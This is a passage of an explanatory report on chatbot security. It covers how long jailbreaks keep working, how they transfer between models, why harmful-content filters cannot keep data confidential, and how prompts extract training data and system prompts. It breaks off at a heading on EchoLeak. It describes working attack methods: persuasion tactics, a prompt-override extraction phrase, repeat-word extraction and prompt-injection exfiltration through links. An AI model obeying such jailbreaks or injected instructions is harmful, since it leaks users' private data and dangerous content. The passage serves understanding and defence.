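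Even a quick fix may not last. In June 2026 the security company Mindgard reported a bypass involving images in ChatGPT. After a fix, small changes to the original were enough to produce a new bypass, as one would expect if the fix had only taught the safeguards to recognise particular examples.

Small edits can also ruin a jailbreak. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning, for example, became much less effective when they replaced a single phrase. Someone who edits an old prompt at random may therefore make it worse, and may need many tries to find an edit that gets past a new safeguard and keeps the prompt effective. A program can make those tries easily, but an impatient person with a copied prompt may well give up.

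### The technique

Jailbreak techniques keep working much longer than individual prompts do. Inception is a more elaborate form of the role-play in the DAN prompts of 2022, and GAO's investigators succeeded by improvising after the ready-made prompts had failed.

The most careful repeat test of a technique comes from the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, July 2025) found that principles of persuasion that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The model complied with 33.3% of objectionable requests when the prompt used no persuasion and 72.0% when it used persuasion.

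Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, then ran a larger experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, newer models that reason before they answer. They asked for help making six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, for a total of 126,000.

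| Principle | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (the user starts with an easier, related request) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (the person asking is close to the user) | 23% | 45% |
| Social proof (others commonly ask the same thing) | 57% | 76% |
| Authority (the request comes from an expert) | 25% | 35% |
| Scarcity (time is running out) | 54% | 63% |
| Liking (the user praises the model) | 19% | 26% |
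| Reciprocity (the user has done the model a favour) | 24% | 31% |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% |

Persuasion added 16 percentage points on average, compared with almost 39 in the first study. Because the two control rates are so close, the odds also give a fair summary of the change:

odds = compliance rate ÷ (1 − compliance rate)

Persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by about five in the first study and by 1.9 in the second. (The school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, slightly overstates the latter as more than double.) The models sometimes detected the persuasion, and one model's hidden reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to flatter it.

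Some of this apparent progress may come from asking for something more serious, because Meincke and colleagues changed the request as well as the models. They describe the earlier request, to insult the user, as an easier one. The control rate of 35.3% is also a poor measure of how well these models guard dangerous information in general, because the researchers ran a pilot test and kept only substances that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. That choice makes sense for detecting an effect of persuasion, because a model that always refuses leaves nothing to measure, but it excludes the requests that developers guard against best.

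Some effects were also much larger than the average. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped with a steroid 6% of the time when a stranger asked and 66% when the user's sister asked, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Starting with an easier request worked 83% of the time across all three models. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles, because a lot depended on how they worded each one, but a user who can try all seven will care more about the best result than the average.

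Some techniques have weakened much more. According to OpenAI's figures, forged reasoning almost always worked on GPT-5.1 but rarely worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because OpenAI could generate vast numbers of forged passages and train against them. Persuasion is harder to train away, because models learn from ordinary human writing that people help their friends and defer to experts, and developers then reward them for being cooperative. Training a model to ignore all social cues would probably also make it a worse assistant.

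### How long experts need to find a new one

If old jailbreaks do stop working, a chatbot's protection depends on how long it takes to find a new one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, has its experts search for universal jailbreaks and records how long the search takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gives the main finding of the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

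In a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI reported that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is where the factor of about 40 comes from (420 ÷ 10 = 42) (Davies, 2025). Scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097), so the improvement did not come automatically with more capable models. Davies attributes it to the engineering work that some companies put into their safeguards.

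Gains in resistance to jailbreaks are very uneven. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies said some companies' latest models took closer to 30 minutes and others closer to five hours. Open models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The team eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

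Having to spend seven hours finding a jailbreak is a serious obstacle for one person acting alone, especially since most people lack the skill of AISI's testers. It is a much smaller obstacle once someone publishes the jailbreak, because seven hours divided among 1,000 users is about 25 seconds each. The benefit of making jailbreaks slower to find therefore depends on how quickly the developer learns of a shared jailbreak and blocks it, and nobody has published good figures on that.

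Tests from 2026 suggest that the gap between companies persists. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a search guided by experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as a random search.

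Whether a search finds a jailbreak still depends on who is searching. AISI's experts did find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which produced forbidden answers to every malicious hacking question that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The leaderboard's search may have been less thorough, or OpenAI may have fixed the problem before then, since it updated its safeguards after AISI's test. AISI tried to check the final version but couldn't because of a configuration problem.

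### Carry-over through a shared base model

A jailbreak found on one model sometimes works on others, which is called transfer. Transfer determines whether a prompt still works after a company replaces its model, and whether an attacker can practise on a free open model before trying a commercial one. The most detailed study of transfer, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), examines whether a developer who built the same model twice would get the same weaknesses both times.

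Pre-training depends partly on chance, because a number called a seed determines the model's random starting values and the order in which it reads the data. Chang and colleagues used a public collection of small models, each with a billion parameters, that has three models for each of 25 mixtures of training text. The three models differ only in their seed. The researchers made two chat models from each of the 75 base models, using the same safety training but changing the order of the examples, which gave them 150 chat models.

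They then sent each model 3,212 prompts that wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak, and sampled 20 answers to each prompt, for a total of over nine million answers. For every prompt, they recorded how often each model did not refuse. This gives each model a profile of 3,212 numbers, and the correlation between two profiles shows whether the same prompts work on both models. A correlation of 1 means the profiles rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

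Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate, and this noise would make even two identical models look a little different. The researchers corrected for it with a standard formula:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

A model's reliability is how well one half of its answers predicts the other half, adjusted for the full number of answers. If the observed correlation between two models were 0.76 and each had a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation would be 0.76 ÷ 0.95 = 0.80.

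The table gives the main results. The third column shows how well the most effective 10% of prompts on one model worked on the other, relative to the first. The last column covers 91 jailbreak templates, wordings that a user can put around any request.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Success of the strongest prompts on the other model | Best template stays the best |
|---|---|---|---|
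| The same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 67% of pairs |
| The same training text, but separate pre-training | 0.811 | 93.1% | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | – |

Two copies of one base model had almost exactly the same weaknesses. Pre-training the model again on the same text lowered the correlation in weaknesses by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. This pattern held for all 25 mixtures of text, for models with 150 and 300 million parameters, with a different set of safety training data, and when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand.

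The training text mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variation between models in average failure rate. The base model accounted for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. A developer who chooses the text carefully may therefore get a model that fails less often, but can't predict which prompts will still work.

Chang and colleagues pre-trained one of the models twice more from its original seed, on their own computers. The new models resembled the original barely more than a model with a different seed did, so the seed itself was not the cause. Tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic can add up over a long training run. The weaknesses are specific to each run, and so distinctive that 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to identify which of the 75 runs a model came from 98% of the time.

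Strong jailbreaks transfer between separately trained models (third column). Prompts in the top tenth for one model worked about 93% as often on a model from a separate run. Across twelve of the models, 4.7% of the prompts (about 150) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7% (about 215) worked no more than one time in ten on any. The choice of model matters for the large group in between. An attacker who switches to a new model may find that a favourite prompt works less well, but will probably find one that works in a list of 50.

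These results suggest that a jailbreak is more likely to survive an update that keeps the same base model than a switch to a newly pre-trained one, and that different products built on one open model share many of its weaknesses. The experiment probably overstates how well jailbreaks survive a commercial update, though. Chang and colleagues changed only the order of the safety examples between two copies, whereas a developer who has learned of a jailbreak will add new examples aimed at it. The models were also tiny by today's standards and had no filters, and the researchers counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak.

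### Carry-over through similar representations

Separately built models may share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways, as Angell and colleagues proposed. To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each of their 20 open models and found, for every prompt, the 100 others whose activations were closest to it. If G and G′ are the sets of links between neighbours in two models, the similarity is:

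similarity = links in both G and G′ ÷ links in either

If half of each prompt's neighbours were the same in both models, the similarity would be 50 ÷ 150, or one third.

None of the 380 pairs of models had both high similarity and poor transfer. But some pairs with low similarity had good transfer, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. If leading models come to represent text in increasingly similar ways, as some researchers expect, a jailbreak that works on one would be more likely to work on the others.

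Angell and colleagues also tested whether greater similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer better. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the trained model's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The imitator came to represent text more as the original model did, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original.

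The training used no harmful answers from the target, so an attacker could in principle collect thousands of ordinary answers from a closed chatbot, which no filter would block, and train an open model on them. The attacker could then search for jailbreaks on their own computer, where account bans and monitoring can't interrupt the search. But all the targets in this experiment were open models, and a jailbreak that transfers to a commercial model still has to get past filters that the imitating model doesn't have.

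Angell and colleagues' account would predict the near-perfect match that Chang and colleagues found, because two chat models trained from one base model probably represent text in nearly the same way. It would also explain why even models trained on different text had much in common, if they all learned similar representations of the same language.

Transfer between finished products is harder to explain because their safeguards differ too. In 2025, the Inception jailbreak worked on eight services with almost the same wording. Landymore describes another jailbreak from that spring that combined role-play with odd formatting and worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Copilot and Claude 3.7. By August 2026, the leaderboard's tests had found many universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and none for Claude or GPT. Jailbreaks therefore probably transfer less reliably between the leading services than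 they used to, mostly because some companies have strengthened their safeguards much more than others.

### Why nobody knows the typical lifetime

Published retests are misleading because people mostly write about jailbreaks that still work. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 2% might still work a year later. If researchers reported only the successes, readers would see 20 accounts of jailbreaks that nobody fixed and none of the 980 failures. Companies have the opposite incentive and tend to publish the techniques they have defeated. Neither kind of report can show what share of jailbreaks survives.

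Retests are also hard to interpret because a company can change a filter or system prompt, or route some requests to a different model, without notice and under the same model name. If a prompt that worked in March fails in June, the cause could be new training, a new filter or chance. To separate these, a tester has to send the prompt many times on both dates, and outsiders usually can't go back to the March version.

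The research lacks a study that follows a fixed set of prompts for years. The studies described here either test old prompts once or write new prompts for new models. A good long-term study would choose its prompts before anyone knew which would last, send each one many times every month, and score the answers the same way throughout. It would record the exact model version wherever the company reveals it, and include an open model that never changes to show how much the scores vary by chance.

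A study of how long jailbreaks keep working would need to keep half of its prompts secret, because public prompts end up in safety training. Chang and colleagues had to discard test prompts that were already in their models' training data. If the public prompts stopped working while the secret ones kept working, that would suggest developers had mostly learned to block known wordings. If both halves became less effective together, the models would have become harder to jailbreak more generally.

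## Why blocking harmful text does not keep data confidential

Even if no prompt could get a chatbot to produce harmful text, a patient's clinic letter could still reach a stranger. Whether a text is harmful depends mostly on its content, but sharing even a harmless letter breaches confidentiality if the wrong person receives it.

### One sentence and two readers

Take the sentence "Her appointment is at three." If a clinic's chatbot includes it in a summary for the patient, nothing is wrong. If the chatbot sends it to a stranger who asked about her, it has leaked her data. Now suppose a filter checks the sentence in both cases:

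1. The filter takes a text t and returns a decision f(t), which is either "allow" or "block".
2. The text is the same in both cases, so the decision is the same too.
3. If the filter allows the sentence, the stranger learns when the patient will be at the clinic.
4. If the filter blocks it, the patient can't find out about her own appointment.

Whether the filter allows or blocks the sentence, it gets one of the two cases wrong. Randomizing the decision doesn't help. A filter that allows the sentence with probability p leaks it to the stranger with probability p and wrongly refuses the patient with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. More training can't lower that total, because the text doesn't contain the information the filter needs.

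A filter trained on harmful content would let a sentence from a patient's medical letter through both to the patient and to someone who should not see it. The developer could add a rule that blocks anything resembling a medical record, which would stop some leaks but also stop the patient from seeing her own letter. Such rules work well only for text that no user should receive, such as the password to the company's database.

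Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the example of a customer service agent that may tell User A's account balance to User A but not to User B. They treat security as a relation between an action and its context, which includes who has logged in, what that person asked for and which flows of information the system permits. If R is the set of permitted flows, an action that sends information from a source s to a recipient s′ is acceptable only if (s, s′) is in R. A filter that reads only the text has no access to s, s′ or R.

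### Noninterference

Computer scientists had a precise definition of this kind of confidentiality long before chatbots. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. Let w be the sequence of everything that all users do, and let P(w) be the same sequence with the first group's actions deleted. If see(u, w) is what user u sees after w, noninterference requires that

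see(u, w) = see(u, P(w))

for every possible sequence w and every user u in the second group. If the first group is the patient and the second is the stranger, the stranger's screen must look exactly as it would if she had never used the service. Moving her appointment from three to four must change nothing on it.

Keeping data confidential can require hiding even whether it exists. In one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples, some users can create and edit a file, but their commands must not affect what user u sees. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system has to keep telling u that it doesn't exist, even after someone creates it. A clinic's chatbot would fail this requirement if it answered "I can't discuss that patient" for some names and "I have no record of that person" for others. Both replies are harmless text, but the difference between them reveals who is a patient.

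Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, compare probabilities. For every answer y that the stranger might see, the ideal condition is

P(y | her appointment is at three) = P(y | her appointment is at four)

They proved a slightly weaker version, in which a secret may affect whether a program finishes, for a small programming language for AI agents.

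Noninterference compares two possible histories, but a filter can check only the one that happened. Suppose the stranger asks for the time of the appointment, and a model with no access to the clinic's diary correctly guesses three o'clock. Nothing has leaked, because the model would have been just as likely to guess three if the appointment had been at four. If a model with access to the diary gives the same answer because it read the entry, that is a leak. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* makes the general point that security properties "cannot be captured by simply outlawing certain behaviours".

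Blocking can even cause a leak. Imagine a filter that has the clinic's diary and blocks any answer that gives the stranger the correct time. The stranger asks the chatbot to write "Her appointment is at one", then the same sentence with two, three and so on. The filter blocks only the true sentence, so the stranger learns the time. Garby and colleagues describe a related flaw in CaMeL, a system that tracks where an assistant's data comes from and stops secrets from reaching the wrong place. Whether CaMeL blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, and the software around it would try again. An attacker could use these repeated attempts to extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

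Goguen and Meseguer's approach doesn't cover everything that affects confidentiality, such as how a system establishes who its users are and what people can infer from information they are allowed to see. For example, a colleague with access to the patient's work calendar might guess a good deal from a free afternoon every third Tuesday.

### When a flow of information is proper

Noninterference tests whether one person's data affects what another person sees, but someone still has to decide which effects to forbid. For example, the clinic's actions should affect what the patient sees. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that information flows properly when it follows the norms of its setting, such as medicine, education or friendship.

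Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow with five parameters, all of which have to be specified before anyone can judge it:

| Parameter | In the example |
|---|---|
| Subject (whom the information is about) | The patient |
| Sender | The clinic |
| Recipient | The patient |
| Type of information | The time of an appointment |
| Transmission principle (the condition on which it passes) | In medical confidence |

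Sending a patient's information to their employer is improper. It may be proper if the patient has agreed to it, because the transmission principle is then consent. A filter that processes only the sentence containing the information can identify the type of information and perhaps its subject, but it cannot reliably determine the rest, including who the recipient is and whether the patient agreed.

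On this account, privacy differs from secrecy. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But the same purpose can justify giving a patient's details to public health officials, even against the patient's wishes, to stop a disease from spreading. A chatbot that refused to discuss anyone's health would therefore block many proper flows of information.

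The theory gives some weight to established norms, and Nissenbaum concedes that critics may see those norms as mostly serving the powerful. A criticism that matters more for chatbots comes from the computer scientist Anupam Datta, who has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for how the recipient uses the information. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded. When a patient pastes a letter into a chatbot, the company receives the same text from the same person whether it only answers her question or also trains a model on the letter, but many people would object only to the training.

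*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) counts sharing as appropriate only when the recipient has a legitimate role and the present situation calls for the information. Knowing the recipient's identity is therefore not enough to decide whether to share data. A doctor who is entitled to a patient's test results during a consultation is not entitled to them when interviewing that patient as a prospective tenant.

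### Telling the filter who is asking

A filter that receives the reader's identity and rights along with the text can allow the sentence for the patient and block it for the stranger, so the argument from the two readers no longer applies. But such a filter is doing access control, deciding who may see or do what. It uses a classifier to estimate the answer, which is sometimes wrong, while ordinary access control software looks the answer up in a list of permissions.

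Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one fixed operation, such as issuing a refund or delivering a file, and four sets of evidence about who had authorised it. Two sets made the operation lawful and two made it forbidden, so a reviewer that always allowed or always blocked operations would be wrong half the time.

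The main test used 40 of the scenarios, with 80 lawful and 80 forbidden cases. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed all 80 lawful operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. This roughly fits the argument from the two readers, because the operations themselves looked harmless. Two models that were given the authorisation policy, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, got all 160 cases right. So a classifier can apply permissions well when someone supplies them.

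The same two models did worse on 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two access control programs, OpenFGA and Cedar. The programs' decisions served as the correct answers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Forbidden requests approved (of 448) | Lawful requests approved (of 767) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.1% | 1 | 757 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 84.2% | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4% | 261 | 656 |

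Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved only one request, letting a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. The safeguard model wrongly denied requests, such as Diana's request to access an expense claim she had submitted. Jing and colleagues also tried requiring both models to approve each request. This prevented the error with Bob's request but blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had allowed on its own.

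One wrong approval in 448 is a very good result for a classifier, but at that rate a service that received 10,000 forbidden requests a day would approve about 22 of them. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single error. Where exact permissions exist, as they did here, it makes more sense to let the access control program decide. A model is more useful when people give permission in ordinary language, for example in an email handing a case to a colleague.

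Weaker models make many more mistakes. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), Klisura, Khoury and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a user's permissions along with questions about a database. On one set of questions, it refused only 71% of those it should have. Adding a separate step to check each database query against the permissions raised the figure to 86%. All the systems they tested became less reliable as the policies got longer and more complex.

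The filter also requires the user's identity to be verified through a login or something similar, because a stranger can type that he is the patient's doctor.

Even an output filter that never made a mistake would check only the text that passes through it. It would not stop an employee from reading the logs or a thief from copying the database, and it might not check what the model puts into a web search.

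### What a jailbreak can reach

People also make the opposite mistake and assume that anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot can read everybody's conversations. A model produces an answer y by sampling from

P(y | context, weights)

where the weights are the model's parameters. The patient's conversation is ordinarily not in the stranger's context or, unless the company trained on it, in the weights. A jailbreak can make the model more willing to write things, but doesn't give it any new data to draw on. The model may well respond to a request for someone else's chat by inventing a convincing one.

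In one experiment, AI agents disclosed far more confidential details when the records were in their context. *HEAMS* (2026) reports results for agents with different memory systems on 729 tasks, in which they had to share some details from a set of records and withhold others. With the records in the context, agents disclosed 50.8% of the details they should have withheld. Without any memory of the records, they disclosed 1.2%, presumably by guessing or because the task itself revealed those details. Removing the records also reduced the share of helpful answers from 95% to 34%.

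A jailbreak can therefore be a threat to confidentiality when the attacker's own session contains, or can fetch, something the attacker shouldn't have:

- **Hidden text in the context.** This includes the system prompt and any documents the operator has added. A shop that put all its customers' orders into every conversation would be relying on the model's refusals to keep them apart.
- **Data that the assistant's tools can fetch.** In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee with no right to see salaries asks an assistant for them, and the assistant gets them using its own access to the personnel database. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy". It may not take a jailbreak, because a request for salaries doesn't look harmful.
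- **Memorised training data.** Some prompts can draw passages of it out of a model.

Google's reward programme for security flaws makes a similar distinction. Under its published rules (Google, 2023), a jailbreak that produced forbidden content "in your own session" earned nothing, while a hidden prompt injection that changed a victim's account qualified. Extracting a system prompt qualified only if the prompt contained sensitive information. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) explained that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their effect on users hard to assess. They also gave practical reasons, such as the difficulty of telling one jailbreak from another, and agreed that jailbreaks do real harm. Google still excluded jailbreaks when it revised its rewards in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers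 Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

### The four combinations

Because output safety and confidentiality are separate properties, a system can have both, either one or neither.

| | Data stays confidential | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe output | The assistant tells the patient that her appointment is at three. | The assistant tells a stranger that her appointment is at three. |
| Harmful output | A jailbroken chatbot uses its general knowledge to explain how to make a nerve agent. | The assistant writes a stranger a blackmail letter that quotes the patient's medical records. |

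A good filter for harmful content would block the nerve agent instructions, but it would let both the patient and the stranger see her appointment time. It would probably block the blackmail letter because of the threats, which would also keep the medical details in the letter from the stranger. But the stranger could write the threats himself and ask only for a plain summary of the records, which would contain nothing the filter is meant to block.

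## How prompts can draw private data out of a chatbot

A prompt can extract private data from a model's training data, its context, or the mail and files that a connected assistant can fetch. Training data is hard to extract on demand because an attacker has little control over which passages come out. Text in the context is much easier to extract. A connected assistant can leak the contents of a mailbox to someone who has never messaged the assistant directly.

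### Memorised training data

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data, and it follows from the way developers train models. For a text made up of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

loss = −log P(x₁) − log P(x₂ | x₁) − … − log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model gave every token in a text a probability of 1, the loss would be zero and the model would recite the text word for word. A model never gets close to this with most texts, because each one is a tiny part of the training data and the model mostly learns what the text has in common with others. But every extra copy of a passage raises the same probabilities again.

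Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduced a passage that appeared 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. That is roughly the cube of the number of copies (10³ = 1,000), so doubling the copies would make the model reproduce the passage about eight times as often. A model trained on deduplicated data reproduced about one-twentieth as much of its training text.

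These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that larger models memorise more, and that a model is more likely to reproduce a text if the training data contains more copies of it or the prompt includes more of it. Someone who already has most of a document therefore has a better chance of getting the rest than someone who knows only a name. If a company trained a model on the patient's chats, a clinic letter she pasted once would probably not come out word for word, but an email signature she pasted a hundred times would be at more risk.

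The first well-known extraction from a large model came from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and looked for samples to which GPT-2 gave an unusually high probability. One of their scores was in essence

score = P(text | GPT-2) ÷ P(text | another model)

A common phrase scores low because both models give it a high probability, whereas a stranger's phone number gets a high probability only from a model that has memorised it. With OpenAI's help, the researchers checked 1,800 promising samples and found that 604 contained text copied exactly from the training data. One contained a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number.

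GPT-2 was trained only on public web pages, so an attacker could have found all this with a search engine, except where the pages had since disappeared. But the person had posted those details as the contact for a software project. The model could repeat them to anyone in any setting, which breaks the norms of the original setting in Nissenbaum's sense. GPT-2 also combined memorised facts wrongly. In one sample, it described a real murder but named a victim of a later, unrelated shooting as the killer.

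In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes stopped behaving like a chatbot and began to write what looked like raw web text, some of which was training data. They had first tried older extraction methods, which made ChatGPT seem resistant. Only 0.02% of the tokens it wrote belonged to passages copied from the web, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training.

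Nasr and colleagues spent $200 to recover more than 10,000 different memorised passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a nine-terabyte collection of web text, so the true number was probably higher. They searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their collection. Of 15,000 sampled outputs, 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

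OpenAI's chat training had therefore hidden the memorised text without removing it, much as refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in place. An ordinary test could easily have missed this. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages they had already extracted from it, the model completed only 3.5% of them exactly. The attack did not work on any of the other commercial models they tried. They told OpenAI about the attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

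The same trick still worked on one product a year later. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had tested 17 popular chatbot services by November 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*. Asking for endless repetition extracted training data in 2.4% of attempts, or about 10 of 425. All of these came from one service, so roughly 10 of the 25 attempts on it must have succeeded. In the example Unit 42 published, the leaked text came from a public web page about programming. Attempts to extract personal information almost never succeeded on any of the services.

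More recent attacks have recovered far longer texts. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked for the rest. If a model refused, they randomly respelled and reshuffled the instruction until a version worked. Once a model complied, they kept asking it to continue. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

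| Model | Versions tried before one worked | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. They do show that a commercial chatbot can hold more than small fragments of its training data. But most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less, and Harry Potter is very different from a private letter because fans have copied and quoted it all over the web.

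Personal details are harder to study, because a model asked for an email address will readily invent one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) therefore counts only addresses that researchers could find in the model's training data. They sent an email header with blank fields 5,000 times to GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Its answers contained 374 different addresses from the staff emails of Enron, a collapsed energy company. Those emails became public and are now a standard research collection.

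Later training can make this kind of leak worse even if the training involves no personal data. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers rewarded three models for answering harmless factual questions correctly. Afterwards it was easier to extract Enron addresses that the models had memorised long before. None of the models produced any of the decoy addresses, which were not in their training data, so they were recalling addresses and not guessing them. The models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a developer who tested only for harmful answers would have missed the increase in leaks.

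A company that trains on its users' conversations would probably use them in these later stages of training, and some evidence suggests that models memorize such material well. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) found that open models readily reproduce examples from their later training. Many of the copies differ trivially from the originals, so a search for exact matches would have missed at least 90% of what the researchers could extract.

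None of these studies recovered a user's conversation from a commercial chatbot. Outsiders who did would struggle to prove it, because they can't check the chatbot's answer against training data that the company keeps secret.

### System prompts and uploaded files

A model can repeat text from its context without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models will copy a passage from the prompt at essentially the same rate whether or not it was in their training data. Researchers can mistake this copying for memorisation. It is also a security problem for chatbot operators, because the model can copy the system prompt and any attached files just as easily.

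Many operators add a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep it secret. That line is one more instruction in the same text, and the model follows it about as reliably as other instructions. Unit 42's testers extracted system prompts in 9.9% of attempts by telling the chatbot to disregard its instructions and print them. None of their other single-message techniques revealed a system prompt, and neither did gradual escalation, although it was one of the best ways to get harmful content. Conley and Chang's much higher figure of 41% came from different prompts and from models without the safeguards of a finished product.

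A filter that blocks exact copies of a secret gives limited protection, since a user can ask for a translation or a summary. The user may also be able to work out the secret from answers that don't contain it. For example, a six-digit code has a million possible values, so 20 yes-or-no questions, each answered with a single harmless word, are enough to find it (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) if the chatbot answers truthfully.

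A chatbot can leak private data from files that its operator adds for everyone, but repeating a file to the user who uploaded it is not a leak. Suppose a clinic gives its public chatbot a staff handbook to answer questions about opening hours, and the handbook also lists the doctors' home phone numbers. Any visitor might get those numbers by asking. The safest assumption is that anyone who can talk to a chatbot can read everything in its context. Passwords and other people's records therefore belong in a separate system that checks permissions before releasing anything.

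Memory features add information from earlier chats to the context. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT logs, the service saved health details that users had never asked it to remember, and it was especially likely to keep details that point to a diagnosis. A user's illness could therefore be in the context of a later chat about something else. This may be merely unsettling if only the user can talk to the chatbot, but it becomes dangerous when a stranger's text can get into the same context.

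### How data leaves a connected assistant

A connected assistant routinely reads text by strangers, such as incoming email. An attacker can use this to steal data in four steps:

1. The assistant reads text that the attacker has written, in an email, a shared file or a web page.
2. The model treats part of that text as an instruction, often because of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues described.
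3. It looks up private data, using the access that the user has given it.
4. It sends the data somewhere the attacker can see.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs both a "source", meaning a way to influence the assistant, and a "sink", meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances.

The last step is getting the data to the attacker. Many assistants can't send email on their own, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can also carry data. When a program opens an address, it sends the whole address to the website, which usually records it. If an assistant adds the patient's diagnosis to the end of an address on the attacker's site and opens it, the attacker can read the diagnosis in the site's records, even if no such page exists.

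A link normally leaks nothing until someone clicks on it. An image is riskier because the application fetches it automatically to display it. Willison (2024) warned that links posted by a chatbot in Slack or Discord can also leak data without a click, because these programs fetch any address in a message to show a preview.

In February 2024, researchers found an early attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a malicious email got Copilot to search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

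### EchoLeak

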